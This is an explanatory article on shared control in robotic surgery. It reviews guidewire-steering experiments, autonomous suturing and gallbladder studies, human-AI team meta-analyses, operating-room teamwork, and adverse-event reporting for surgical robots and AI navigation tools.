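| Safety filter with a barrier function | The limit | As a tool that slows down | Distance to the hazard and the tool's response | Laboratory |

Blending is the worst option in this comparison because it depends on an estimate of the surgeon's intention, which no sensor can measure directly, and gives the least warning when that estimate is wrong. A designer can fix part of this by adding a force at the hand controls that reflects the difference between the surgeon's and the robot's commands, which makes blending close to haptic shared control. A hard fixture can resist the surgeon as much as a robot with a large share of the blended command, but the surgeon can feel where the fixture is and can always back away.

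The methods adopted in clinical practice are those that require the least sensing. In 2021, Battaglia and colleagues observed that most surgical robots in or near clinical use were at one extreme of autonomy or the other. They either made no decisions, like the da Vinci, or worked largely without the surgeon's hand, like the bone-milling ROBODOC. Battaglia and colleagues suggested that both extremes are easier to engineer because a designer can leave out either the machine's intelligence or the unpredictable human.

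Bone and teeth are the main exception, partly because they are stiff. A bone keeps its shape between the scan and the operation, so a boundary drawn on the scan still fits once the system has located the bone. Bowel, liver and blood vessels shift and deform as the surgeon works, so the system would have to constantly redraw a boundary or path from a camera image that blood or smoke may obscure. Haptic guidance in soft tissue therefore lacks a reliable, up-to-date estimate of where the instrument should go. Motors are probably not the obstacle, since teleoperated robots can already apply forces to the surgeon's hands.

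## Do surgeon and robot together perform better than either alone?

A surgeon-robot team can outperform the robot alone and still do worse than the surgeon alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of experiments from many fields, distinguishes two kinds of success. Human augmentation means that the team beats the person alone. Human-AI synergy is harder to reach because the team must also beat the machine alone.

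For a hospital, comparing the team with the surgeon alone matters more than comparing it with the robot alone. Surgeons still control the operations that hospitals perform, as Nordqvist (2026) points out in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*. A hospital that buys a robot with shared control is therefore changing how a surgeon works, not replacing an autonomous machine, so it has no reason to buy one if the team outperforms only the robot. The comparison with the robot alone is still useful to researchers because it shows how badly the robot would do without a person.

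An experiment has to test the person, the machine and the team on the same task to answer both questions. Fischer and colleagues did this in a King's College London study of guidewire steering, published in November 2026.

### A guidewire study with all three arrangements

Participants had to steer a guidewire through a plastic model of one patient's arteries, from the aortic arch to either the internal or the external carotid artery on the right side of the neck. The route was about 425 mm long, and each run had a limit of 240 seconds. Ten of the 13 participants were neurointerventional radiologists, who treat blood vessels in the brain through catheters. This is a small specialty, with only 123 practitioners in the UK in 2025. The other three participants were a trainee in general interventional radiology and two medical students.

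Each participant made six runs by hand, six by direct robot control (teleoperation without AI), six in which they delegated part of the route to the AI, and four in each of the other assisted modes. The AI also made 200 fully autonomous runs.

| Mode | Who moves the wire | Runs that reached the target | Median wrong turns per successful run | Median usability score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
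| By hand | Clinician, at the model | 100% | 0 | Not assessed |
| Direct robot control | Clinician, from the control room | 95% | 1 | 75 |
| AI advice | Clinician, with recommendations on a screen | 92–97% | 1 | 57.5 |
| AI rotation | AI twists, clinician pushes | 92–97% | 1 | 72.5 |
| AI translation | AI pushes, clinician twists | 38% | 0.5 | 50 |
| Delegation of a fixed stretch | AI on that stretch, clinician elsewhere | 92% | 1 (both forms of delegation) | 77.5 (both forms) |
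| Delegation when the clinician chooses | AI while the clinician holds a button | 97% | 1 (both forms of delegation) | 77.5 (both forms) |
| AI alone | AI | 23% | 0 | Not assessed |

Working by hand was also the fastest. The median successful run took 29.5 seconds by hand, 64.4 seconds with direct robot control, 72.2 seconds with delegation and 85.2 seconds with AI rotation. The differences between working by hand and both direct robot control and delegation were statistically significant. None of the assisted modes differed significantly from direct robot control in time or wrong turns.

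The AI alone took a median of 59.5 seconds, less than most of the teams, but this figure covers only successful runs. Because the AI could not recover from a wrong turn, it succeeded only when nothing went wrong. The teams' times include the seconds that clinicians spent backing out of the wrong vessel.

The order of the runs probably favoured manual steering. Fischer and colleagues randomised the order of the other modes for each participant but always put manual steering last, after the participant had already steered through the same arteries 24 times. Practice is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since the specialists also had 2 to 18 years of experience handling real guidewires, but the study cannot show how much of the difference is due to the order.

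### How sharing rescued a weak AI

Fischer and colleagues emphasise that several shared modes succeeded about four times as often as the AI alone. They conclude that an essential advantage of sharing control may be that it makes an imperfect AI usable. The figures support the comparison but show little about what the AI added. When the same people steered the robot without help, they reached the target in 95% of runs, which is also about four times as often as the AI alone.

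In the advice mode, the display showed the AI's movements from moment to moment, including many small pushes, withdrawals and twists as it adjusted the wire before advancing. Participants found the recommendations confusing and hard to follow while they were also watching the X-ray image. Several apparently relied on them less after first trying to follow them. The high success rate in this mode therefore partly reflects how participants performed when they ignored the advice.

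A weak AI can add little to a clinician who already succeeds 95% of the time. Suppose the AI attempts the route first and succeeds 23% of the time. If its failures do no lasting damage, the clinician can then take over with the usual 95% chance of success. The team succeeds in 0.23 + 0.77 × 0.95 = 96% of runs, one percentage point more than the clinician alone. The real clinicians did not delegate this way, but the better shared modes achieved similar success rates.

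Success rates could reveal little benefit, because they could rise by at most five percentage points over direct robot control. If each participant divided the six delegated runs equally between the two forms of delegation, the difference between 97% and 92% is only two runs, 38 successes out of 39 against 36. Time and wrong turns had much more room for improvement, and the AI did not significantly improve either, which is better evidence against a large benefit than the success rates are. A small benefit is still possible, since the study had few participants and they differed a great deal from one another.

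Delegation may have made the work easier. The eleven participants with a background in interventional radiology rated their workload lowest overall with delegation, and rated effort and frustration highest with AI translation. However, no difference between any two modes remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On usability, only delegation and AI translation differed significantly. Eight of the eleven ranked working by hand first. Two ranked delegation first and one ranked it last, and all three were consultants.

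The clinicians preferred working by hand partly because of the robot itself. They complained that it responded to their input with a delay, especially when they twisted the wire, and that they lost the feel of the wire. The median time under direct robot control, without AI assistance, was more than double the median time by hand. Better assistance cannot recover all of that lost time if the robot's hand controls are slow.

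A robot can be worth using even if it is slower, because it lets the clinician sit away from the X-rays and might one day let a specialist treat stroke patients in a distant hospital. For patients with no specialist nearby, the realistic alternative to a robot is a long transfer or no treatment. The most useful human baseline for these patients would be a local doctor with less training, and two medical students are too few to show how much the AI would help that doctor.

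### Why delegation worked and one split failed

The AI succeeded in 81% of runs in simulation and 23% in the physical model. Fischer and colleagues suggest that small errors in tracking and control built up over the long route. If the route consisted of ten equally difficult stretches and one failure ended the run, a drop in the success rate on each stretch from 97.9% to 86.3% would reduce the success rate for the whole route from 81% to 23%.

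A clinician with a hold-to-run button can interrupt this accumulation. The AI only has to perform well while the clinician holds the button, and when it fails, the clinician can correct the mistake and continue the run. Participants used the AI on easy stretches to make progress and on hard ones when their own attempts had failed. They did not need to know in advance exactly where the AI was reliable, as long as they noticed its mistakes and could undo them.

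Participants reported that the AI sometimes left the wire in an awkward position and they had to recover it. This may be why delegation was no faster than direct robot control, even though the AI could be quick when it succeeded. When the AI took over on a fixed stretch, it once pulled the wire out of the scene, and the run failed.

Splitting the movement gave much less consistent results. With AI rotation, where the clinician decides when the wire advances, success stayed about as high as with direct robot control. Clinicians also tended to report less effort and frustration, although this difference was not significant. With AI translation, where the AI decides when the wire advances, success fell to 38%. An assistant that controls only half the movement can reduce success more than one that temporarily controls all of it, if the clinician cannot hold it back.

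The AI's training probably made the problem worse. It had learned in simulation to control both movements together, so it had no experience of a partner who twisted the wire at a different moment, and its pushes suited the twists it would have made itself. Fischer and colleagues suggest training future controllers to take account of what the clinician is doing. This might make AI translation workable, so the 38% may not apply to other systems in which software pushes the wire.

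### Robots that have operated on tissue

Demonstrations on animal tissue have come closer to real operations, but most measure the robot's ability, not the value of the team. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) was the best-known example before robots began to learn surgery from recordings. In 2022, its developers reported that it had joined sections of intestine by keyhole surgery in four pigs. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* describes STAR's needle placement, stitch spacing and stitch depth as more consistent than those of expert surgeons in the same controlled setting.

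*Autonomous Robotic Surgery* reports that STAR proposed a plan for the stitches, a person approved it, and the robot carried it out. The robot was therefore working under supervisory control. The result suggests that such a team can space stitches more evenly than surgeons, which matters because a gap between stitches can let the bowel leak. It does not show what the approval contributed, because that would require runs in which the robot carried out its plans without approval.

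STAR also had to repeat some stitches. It placed 66% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt in the living animals, according to *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer*. A supervisor has to care about both how even the finished row of stitches is and how reliably the robot makes it.

#### Learning to remove a gallbladder

STAR relied on near-infrared markers and a hand-built sequence of steps. Three years later, in *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) presented a system that learned from human demonstrations and ran on a da Vinci robot. They tested it on eight ex vivo pig gallbladders (outside the animal's body) not used in its training, and it succeeded on all eight without human intervention. Eight runs are too few to rule out frequent failures.

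The robot performed only part of the gallbladder removal. In 17 steps, it closed the duct and artery with clips and cut between the clips. It paused automatically while people loaded new clips and exchanged the clip applier for the cutter, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*. Nobody corrected its movements during the runs.

The software made the corrections itself, using two trained programs. Every three seconds, the first program processed the five most recent images from the camera inside the surgical field. It selected the next step, such as placing a clip on the left tube, and detected whether the robot had made an error. If so, it issued a correction in words, such as to move the right arm further right. The second program turned the step or correction into about two seconds of movement.

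To teach the robot in *SRT-H* (2025) to recover from errors, people deliberately set up errors, such as a missed grasp, and then demonstrated how to correct them. In one recording on the project page, the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once, and the software redirects it to only one. In others, the software corrects an overshoot and a failed attempt to grasp the gallbladder.

The first program recognised the next step correctly 97% of the time and the need for a correction 95% of the time, but it chose the right kind of correction only 70% of the time. The robot could still succeed because it got another chance three seconds later. Three wrong choices in a row would occur 2.7% of the time if each choice were independent, but a view that leads to one wrong choice is likely to lead to another, so the true figure could be much higher.

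A person could give the robot the same kinds of instruction, and its developers want surgeons to be able to steer it by voice, which would make surgeon and robot more fully a team. The robot received no spoken help in its eight successful runs, so they did not test this kind of teamwork, and there were no failures for a surgeon to prevent. A surgeon's advice might instead save time. In a preliminary comparison, the robot took nearly 41% longer than an expert surgeon, although it moved its instruments more smoothly and over a shorter distance.

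#### From dead tissue to living rabbits

In September 2026, Yee, Oh and colleagues in Seoul reported in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* that a program controlling two robot arms had completed the removal of the appendix in three of four living rabbits. They trained the program on 849 demonstrations, recorded in four other rabbits by sensors fitted to a surgeon's ordinary keyhole instruments.

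A surgeon supervised the robot and pressed a key to move it from one phase to the next, for example from lifting the appendix to approaching it with the cutting instrument. The keypresses replaced software that Yee and colleagues had built to recognise the phases from video, which failed with the endoscope they used for the operations. The robot could apply electric current to the tissue only when several conditions held at once, including a closed instrument jaw and an interlock under the operator's control.

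The rabbit study comes closer to a real division of labour than the gallbladder study. The person judged how far the operation had progressed, which the software could not do reliably, and the robot made the movements. Together they completed three of four attempts, which shows that this arrangement can work in a living animal, but not that it works better than the surgeon whose movements the robot had learned.

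Surgeons also rarely work without help, so "alone" is an odd standard for many operations. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a more realistic comparison in a simulated gallbladder operation. The same surgeon worked with an autonomous assistant and with human assistants of three skill levels. The most skilled was a clinician who had long worked with that surgeon. Keeping the surgeon the same makes it easier to attribute any difference to the assistant, and the comparison addresses whether a hospital would do better with a robot or another trained person.

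### Evidence from outside surgery

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. To compare tasks scored on different scales, they used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

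On average, the teams did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), which is augmentation, but worse than the better of the two partners (g = −0.23), so they did not achieve synergy. Results varied widely between experiments, however, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss compared with the better partner.

The result depended strongly on which partner was better. Where people outperformed the AI, the team beat both, with a g of 0.46. Where the AI outperformed people, the team did worse than the AI, with a g of −0.54. Two tasks from a single experiment illustrate the difference:

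- In sorting photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%. Together they reached 90%.
- In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%. Together they reached 69%, so people would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. For example, someone who knows birds can spot an obviously wrong answer from the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has no good basis for overruling it.

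Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern in 420 papers on generative AI, a newer kind that produces text, images or other content. Teams did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. AI programs found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work.

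#### How far the findings apply to physical control

The guidewire study only partly fits this pattern. Clinicians were much better than the AI in the physical model, and in the 2024 analysis such an advantage usually went with a gain for the team. The clinicians' skill helped them decide when to use the AI and when to take over. But no team significantly outperformed direct robot control, and working by hand gave the best results.

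One likely reason is that rejecting an AI's output takes almost no effort when it is a label on a screen. In more than 95% of the systems that the 2024 analysis covered, the AI gave its input first and a person then made the final decision. A guidewire controller moves the wire itself, so the clinician may have to watch a wrong movement happen before rejecting it, and then has to spend time undoing it.

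Dividing a task is also harder when both partners hold the same instrument. Two partners can work independently if one writes a document's introduction and the other makes its charts, but pushing and twisting a wire must be coordinated at every moment. The 38% success rate for AI translation of the wire shows that poor coordination can lead to failure. The 2026 analysis linked dividing work between people and AI to better results, but could not establish that the division caused them. Its predecessor found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task in advance, and their average gain was not significant.

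The meta-analyses probably apply best to surgical decisions such as approving or changing a plan before the robot moves, which most resemble the tasks in their experiments. If planning software became more accurate than surgeons, surgeons' changes might make its plans worse on average, though the experiments did not test surgical plans. Even that would not be a sufficient reason to remove the surgeon's approval, because an average does not show whether the surgeon would catch the rare plan that could kill a patient.

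### What models and dead tissue leave out

The clinicians rated the realism of the plastic arteries 4.1 out of 5 on average, but noted several differences from real ones. Real arteries carry flowing blood, pulse with each heartbeat and give way when the wire presses on them. They also have smaller branches than the model reproduced, and their friction is different. These differences all affect how the wire moves, so they could change the performance of both the clinician and the AI.

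An organ outside the body does not move with breathing or contract. *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy* lists breathing, gut movements, tissue deformation and the similar textures of different organs among the obstacles to autonomous surgery. In the 2026 *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery*, a surgeon at a console controlled humanoid robots as they removed the gallbladders of two living pigs. A keyhole instrument has to pivot where it enters the body, and those pivot points shifted as the animals breathed and the robots' bases drifted slightly. A robot that treats such a point as fixed would pull on the body wall.

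Yee and colleagues found direct evidence that what a program learns from dead tissue may not transfer to living tissue. They had also recorded demonstrations on rabbit cadavers, but training the program on these first did not change any of its decisions in the living animals. They therefore argue for collecting demonstrations in living bodies.

None of the eight runs in the gallbladder study included a bleeding artery, the kind of emergency where a surgeon's help would be most valuable. The robot's developers did use red dye to imitate the appearance of blood, and the robot still performed well even though it had not trained on such images. This is a fair test of whether a change of colour confuses the software. But a bleeding artery keeps filling the view with blood until someone finds the source and closes it.

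Neither study provides much evidence about unusual anatomy. The eight gallbladders were new to the robot and differed from one another, but surgeons usually remove a gallbladder because it is diseased, and inflammation can hide the structures they need to identify. The guidewire AI had an even easier test in this respect. Its 23% success rate was on arteries that were difficult to navigate, but it had practised on the same patient's arteries in simulation, where the software randomly enlarged, shrank or rotated them.

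The most serious omission is the risk of injury, because a wrong turn that is harmless in a plastic model can tear or pierce a patient's vessel wall. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, letting the AI try first added one percentage point to the success rate. That gain would disappear if just one in about 60 of the AI's failures did irreversible harm. If one in ten did, the team would succeed in 89% of runs, compared with 95% for a clinician who steered the robot without the AI.

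## How does a robot change the work of the whole operating-room team?

Experiments on shared control usually pair one clinician with one robot, but in a hospital several people work around the robot, and most never touch its hand controls. The bedside assistant, often a junior surgeon or a specially trained nurse, stands beside the patient in sterile clothing, exchanges the robot's instruments and works a suction tube or grasper through an extra incision. The scrub nurse looks after the sterile instruments. The circulating nurse stays outside the sterile area, fetches supplies and moves equipment. The anaesthetist keeps the patient unconscious, breathing and stable.

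Until the 1980s, the surgeon saw far more of the operation than anyone else in the room. Keyhole surgery then put a camera's view of the operation on screens that the whole team could see. This shared view let nurses and assistants take on more of the work, according to *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026). Robotic surgery keeps the shared view but moves the surgeon away from the operating table.

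### Working with a surgeon across the room

At a closed console like the da Vinci's, the surgeon looks into a viewer that hides the room. The surgeon can't see when an assistant is pointing at something, a nurse hasn't heard a request, or a robotic arm is pressing on the patient's leg. The team also can't see the surgeon's face or follow the surgeon's eyes.

In open surgery, a surgeon can ask for an instrument by holding out a hand, and a scrub nurse who knows the surgeon may already have it ready. Experienced teams rely on such unspoken cues and shared expectations. A surgeon at a robot's console has to ask aloud, usually through a microphone and loudspeaker, and then wait for the assistant to swap instruments. When the surgeon calls for "suction", two people may each think the other will respond. Teams can reduce such errors by addressing people by name, repeating each request and announcing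 when they have done it.

The surgeon and the assistant also see different things. The surgeon sees the tissue magnified and in three dimensions. The assistant usually sees it on a flat screen, but also sees the arms, the incisions and the patient's body. The assistant may be the first to notice that two arms are about to collide, but only the surgeon knows whether the instrument on one of them can safely let go. The anaesthetist's main difficulty is reaching the patient, because the arms and the cart that carries them can be in the way.

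The team therefore has to build its situation awareness from what several people say. Everyone in an operating room can look at the same screen without knowing what the others have noticed, as can the brigade commander and his staff at their shared display.

### What observers have found

Researchers study this work by sitting in on operations and recording flow disruptions. A common definition of a flow disruption is a "deviation from the natural progression of an operation", which *What do nurses experience in communication when assisting in robotic surgery* takes from the human-factors researcher Ken Catchpole. The observer classifies each disruption by type, such as communication or equipment, and by phase of the operation. The samples are small because an observer has to attend every case. For *Room Size Influences Flow in Robotic-Assisted Surgery* (2021), Kanji, Cohen and colleagues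 observed 56 general, urological and gynaecological operations at two academic hospitals over a year and a half.

*Team interactions in robotic-assisted surgery*, a literature review, found seven empirical articles on flow disruptions. They consistently reported that disruptions were frequent and had negative effects. Several identified port placement and docking as the phases most prone to delays in coordination. Ports are the tubes through which instruments enter the body, and docking means attaching the robot's arms to them. These phases probably cause trouble because the staff have to bring a large machine up to an unconscious patient without touching anything sterile, and they can't start until the ports are in the right places and the instruments are ready.

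Catchpole and colleagues recorded a case in which a technical limitation of the robot created work for the whole team. The robot gave the surgeon no sense of touch, so the surgeon did not feel a curved needle catch on a port. The needle broke off inside the patient, and the team had to make a long search for the fragment.

Nurses deal with many of the smaller disruptions. They respond to alarms from the robot and the patient monitors, exchange instruments and clean the camera lens. The lens may need cleaning so often because the console's high-quality picture also enlarges specks of dirt. Several studies in the nursing review counted a new team member still learning the equipment as an interruption, which hospitals can hardly avoid because new nurses need training.

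Wong and Crowe (2023), in *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery*, conclude that the main contributor to disruptions is the separation of the surgeon from the patient and the team. This is plausible, but the counts of disruptions are not firm evidence for it, because studies have used their own categories, often without defining them clearly. If a nurse mishears a request and fetches the wrong stapler, one observer may record a communication problem and another a coordination or equipment problem. Adding up counts from different studies or ranking the categories by frequency is therefore unreliable.

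Counting disruptions also gives a dirty lens the same weight as a broken needle. Communication disruptions tend to accompany longer operations and greater blood loss, but either could cause the other, because a difficult operation takes longer, causes more bleeding and gives people more to talk about. Wong and Crowe say only that disruptions may be associated with errors. Their possible remedies include checklists, team briefings, training and changes to the room, and they call for research into which disruptions matter and which remedies work.

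### Converting to open surgery in an emergency

Teams sometimes have to abandon the robot halfway through an operation. In many cases they have time to do it calmly, for example when the camera fails and nothing is bleeding. A torn blood vessel leaves much less time. Suppose that a large vein tears while a surgeon at a da Vinci console is removing a kidney, and that the surgeon cannot repair it with the robot. The details vary with the robot and the hospital, but the team has to do roughly the following:

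1. The surgeon announces the conversion and presses on the tear with a robotic instrument. The surgeon now has to stay at the console to keep up the pressure, although the patient needs a surgeon at the table.
2. The bedside assistant passes gauze through a port and takes over the pressure with a handheld instrument. Meanwhile the anaesthetist calls for blood and treats the falling blood pressure, and the circulating nurse summons help and brings the instruments for open surgery.
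3. The assistant takes out the robotic instruments, leaving until last any that still holds the vein. Each one has to let go of tissue and straighten its wrist first, or it may tear something on the way out. If the robot has lost power, the assistant may need a special tool to open the jaws by hand.
4. The assistant detaches the arms from the ports, and only then does the circulating nurse move the robot away. If the robot moved first, its arms would drag the ports through the abdominal wall. The operating table must usually stay still until then for the same reason.
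5. The surgeon puts on a sterile gown and gloves, opens the abdomen and controls the vein directly. If the assistant is a surgeon who can do this, the team need not wait.

Several of these jobs happen at the same time, and each depends on someone hearing the first announcement. The team also needs to know in advance who will make the incision. Planning this would matter even more in long-distance surgery, because the surgeon at the console could not walk to the table.

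Deciding too late to convert can harm a patient as much as converting badly. Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, describe a chest operation in which an electronic component failed and the robot stopped with an unrecoverable error. The surgeon decided to move the camera by hand instead of converting. The operation became very long, the carbon dioxide that kept the working space open escaped, and the patient was injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues attribute the outcome to a combination of the failed part, inadequate training and troubleshooting, and possibly the surgeon's decision. Focusing on only one of these causes would lead to the wrong remedy, since a team with a more reliable component would still need to learn when to stop using the robot.

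### What adverse-event records can show

The largest collection of such cases is MAUDE, the FDA's public database of reports about medical devices. Alemzadeh and colleagues used software to extract the reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013, then checked the results by hand. They found 10,624 events, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. US hospitals performed more than 1.7 million robotic operations in the same period, so the great majority had no reported problem.

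The commonest malfunctions with a direct effect on patients or operations were quite mundane:

- Broken or burnt pieces of instruments fell into the patient in 1,557 cases. The team nearly always had to interrupt the operation to find them.
- Instruments gave off sparks, or had damaged insulating covers, in 1,111 cases, of which 193 involved injuries such as burns.
- Instruments moved without a command, failed to respond or switched on or off by themselves in 1,078 cases, with 52 injuries and two deaths.

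The teams converted to another technique in 780 cases, 59% of them because of system errors or camera problems. This suggests that staff who rehearse only for bleeding are not preparing for the more common reason to remove the robot.

#### Why the reports do not give a rate

About 98% of the reports that Alemzadeh and colleagues collected came from manufacturers and distributors, who are legally required to report, although people often call these reports voluntary. The record is still incomplete. The database contained malfunctions in 0.46% of operations, while hospitals that published their own figures had an average of 3%.

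Changes in reporting also affect the number of recorded injuries. Of the 1,391 injury reports in those 14 years, 938 reached the FDA in 2013. The manufacturer had changed its reporting practices in 2012, and in early 2013 the FDA and the press raised concerns about the robots' safety. When Alemzadeh and colleagues sorted the cases by the date of the operation instead, the rate of reported injuries and deaths had been roughly constant since 2007, at about 83 per 100,000 operations. They treat this rate as a lower bound.

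A hospital series is a better source for a rate because the hospital knows how many operations it performed. *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies* covers 295 operations with the Senhance robot. Staff documented malfunctions in 3.4% of cases and collisions in 7.8%. The robot probably caused one bladder injury, and that team converted to open surgery. These rates come from two sites using one model of robot, so they cannot represent all hospitals.

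Later analyses of MAUDE have the same weakness. Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, found 546 events in reports from 2017 to 2021, of which 304 were hardware failures during the operation. A hospital can use these counts to decide what to prepare for, but not to estimate how often it will happen. *Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot* used 4,568 reports from 2013 to 2023, and 46% of them involved harm to a patient, compared with 14% in the earlier study by Alemzadeh and colleagues. This difference is not evidence that the danger tripled, because the newer collection was used to train a text classifier and contains fewer reports for 11 years than Alemzadeh and colleagues counted for 2013 alone.

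#### Why they do not give a cause

Alemzadeh and colleagues read the individual reports of injuries and deaths filed before 2013. The reporters attributed 62% of the injuries to device malfunctions and 7% to mistakes by the surgeon or staff. The database exists to collect problems with devices, so a misunderstanding between a surgeon and an assistant is less likely to enter it than a broken instrument, and these percentages don't establish that machines are the far greater danger. For 31% of the deaths, the reports listed no usable cause.

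The same difficulty applies to the AI-guided surgical tools that made news in February 2026. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation republished by Tuoi Tre News, examined reports on TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. TruDi shows surgeons where their handheld instruments are inside the patient's head, but it is not a robot. In 2021 its maker added machine learning that identifies anatomy and calculates a path between two points. The FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in about three years before the change, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events after it. According to these unconfirmed reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly after the system gave a wrong position for an instrument.

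The reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25. The rate per operation would have stayed about the same if surgeons had also used the system nine times as often, but the reports do not include how often they used it. A wrong position also does not establish that the AI was at fault, because a poor match between the scan and the patient would produce the same error. Two patients who had strokes are suing and allege that the AI contributed to their injuries. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the system, says there is no credible evidence of a causal connection. Reuters could not verify the allegations.

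Classifying the reports more carefully would help only a little. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted MAUDE reports by an international list of 27 kinds of device problem, which puts ordinary programs and AI systems in the same software category. To separate the two, an investigator would need the device's record of what it displayed and when, preferably with a video of the operation. An increase in reports like TruDi's is still a good reason to open an investigation, though it cannot determine the outcome.

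### Robots as members of the team

Some robots take over work that assistants and nurses do now. Holding the camera is the most established example. In ordinary keyhole surgery an assistant holds it, sometimes for hours, and has to guess where the surgeon wants to look. A robotic holder keeps the picture steady and moves when the surgeon gives a command, for instance by voice or pedal. An autonomous holder has to find the instruments in the image and keep them in view. If it followed every small movement, the picture would sway constantly, so a designer may let it move only when the instruments leave the middle of the image. This works well unless the surgeon wants to look at something away from the instruments, such as blood collecting at the edge of the picture.

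"Robot assistant" can describe anything from a tool that a surgeon controls continuously to a machine that works by itself, and this is particularly easy to miss in reports about humanoids.

| Robot | Who controls the movements | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Camera holder that follows commands | The surgeon | In clinical use |
| Camera holder that follows the instruments | Software, under the surgeon's oversight | Starting to become practical in the clinic |
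| Machine for chest compressions, such as LUCAS | The machine, once staff have fitted and started it | In clinical use |
| Robot that passes instruments | Software | Research |
| Humanoids that removed gallbladders from two pigs | A surgeon, by teleoperation | Animal experiment |
| Humanoids for work around surgery | Not yet settled | Under exploration |

The humanoids in the pig operations were thus surgical instruments with an unusual shape. They did not decide what to do, and the operations don't show that a humanoid could replace a nurse. The last row refers to an agreement between the company PeritasAI and the American hospital group AdventHealth. The agreement is not evidence that the technology works, since Periop Leader's *Robotic-assisted surgery* reported in May 2026 only that the partners would "explore" how AI and humanoid robots could support surgical operations.

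#### Passing one instrument

In open surgery, the surgeon stands at the table and takes instruments by hand. Suppose a robot has to hand over a clamp, which looks like one of the simplest jobs in the room.

The robot has to find the right clamp on a tray where clamps overlap and some differ only in the curve of the tip. It also has to know that the surgeon wants one. A spoken request is the clearest signal but takes time, so researchers are training software to anticipate the next instrument from video of the operation. If an operation needs 100 instruments and the software is right 95% of the time, the robot will offer the surgeon the wrong one about five times. A scrub nurse who sees the surgeon hesitate can withdraw the clamp before it reaches the surgeon's hand, and a robot would need to recognise that hesitation to do the same.

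The robot must then pass the clamp at the right moment. If it is early, its arm is in the way while the surgeon is still busy, and if it is late, the surgeon has to look up from the wound. The robot must also grip the clamp so that the handle reaches the surgeon's palm facing the right way, and it must not touch anything that is not sterile.

Releasing the instrument is the hardest part of a handover to get right. A 50 g clamp weighs about 0.5 N, which a force sensor in the robot's wrist can measure. The load falls when the surgeon takes the clamp, so the designer could program the gripper to open once the load drops below 0.1 N. But a knock from below can also reduce the load briefly, and the gripper would then drop the clamp on the floor or into the patient. Requiring the load to stay low for a tenth of a second would filter out many knocks, but the surgeon would feel a slight tug each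 time. A longer delay would protect better against knocks but irritate the surgeon more, and the surgeon might start pulling harder.

Many human teams already use a simpler method for scalpels. The nurse puts the blade down in an agreed place and the surgeon picks it up, so the two never hold it together. A robot that did this would not have to judge when to let go. In a da Vinci operation, the recipient would be the bedside assistant, who loads the instruments while the surgeon is at the console.

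### The case for redefining staff jobs

*Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* argues that changes like these will alter every job in the room. Surgeons would spend more time choosing which steps to delegate, supervising them and intervening. Scrub nurses would supervise robots that pass and track instruments, and circulating nurses would coordinate machines that carry supplies. Anaesthetists would rely more on monitoring because they would have less access to the patient. Hospitals would also need people to connect the systems, check their output and repair them during an operation.

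Console surgery has already changed what each team member can see and who can anticipate the next step. Staff have also had to learn to dock the robot, position its arms and work in new ways in a crowded room. If software begins to recognise the stage of an operation or predict a complication, a hospital will have to decide who receives that information and who must act on it. Leaving this to habit would be unwise, because the team's habits developed around a surgeon at the operating table.

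*Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* describes two ways to share information that are difficult to reconcile. In one, the entire team is informed, which may make it easier for a nurse to challenge a surgeon because the nurse has data to point to. In the other, the AI offers options to the surgeon, who selects one and sends instructions to everyone else. This second arrangement would keep the chain of command clear and might simplify questions of liability, but it would restrict information to a few decision-makers and give the nurse less data to support a challenge. A reasonable compromise would be to show warnings to everyone and let the surgeon choose between plans, though nobody has yet shown that this works better.

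It is also uncertain when robotic scrub assistants and supply robots will arrive. They are part of the paper's vision of the future, and the paper says that surgical AI has had limited impact because developers have trained models on too few cases, often only dozens. Rather than rewrite a scrub nurse's job for a machine they cannot buy, hospitals need to train nurses for the consoles and carts they already own and give them time to practise together.

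In a commentary published alongside *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, Zorawar Singh and Louis Kavoussi of Northwell Health accept that AI could standardise surgery and improve its outcomes, but want safeguards so that surgeons can still innovate and develop the judgement to oversee autonomous systems. A surgeon who has rarely done a step by hand may be poor at supervising a robot that does it. In another commentary, Michail Koutentakis and colleagues call for coordinated governance that can keep pace with changes in practice.

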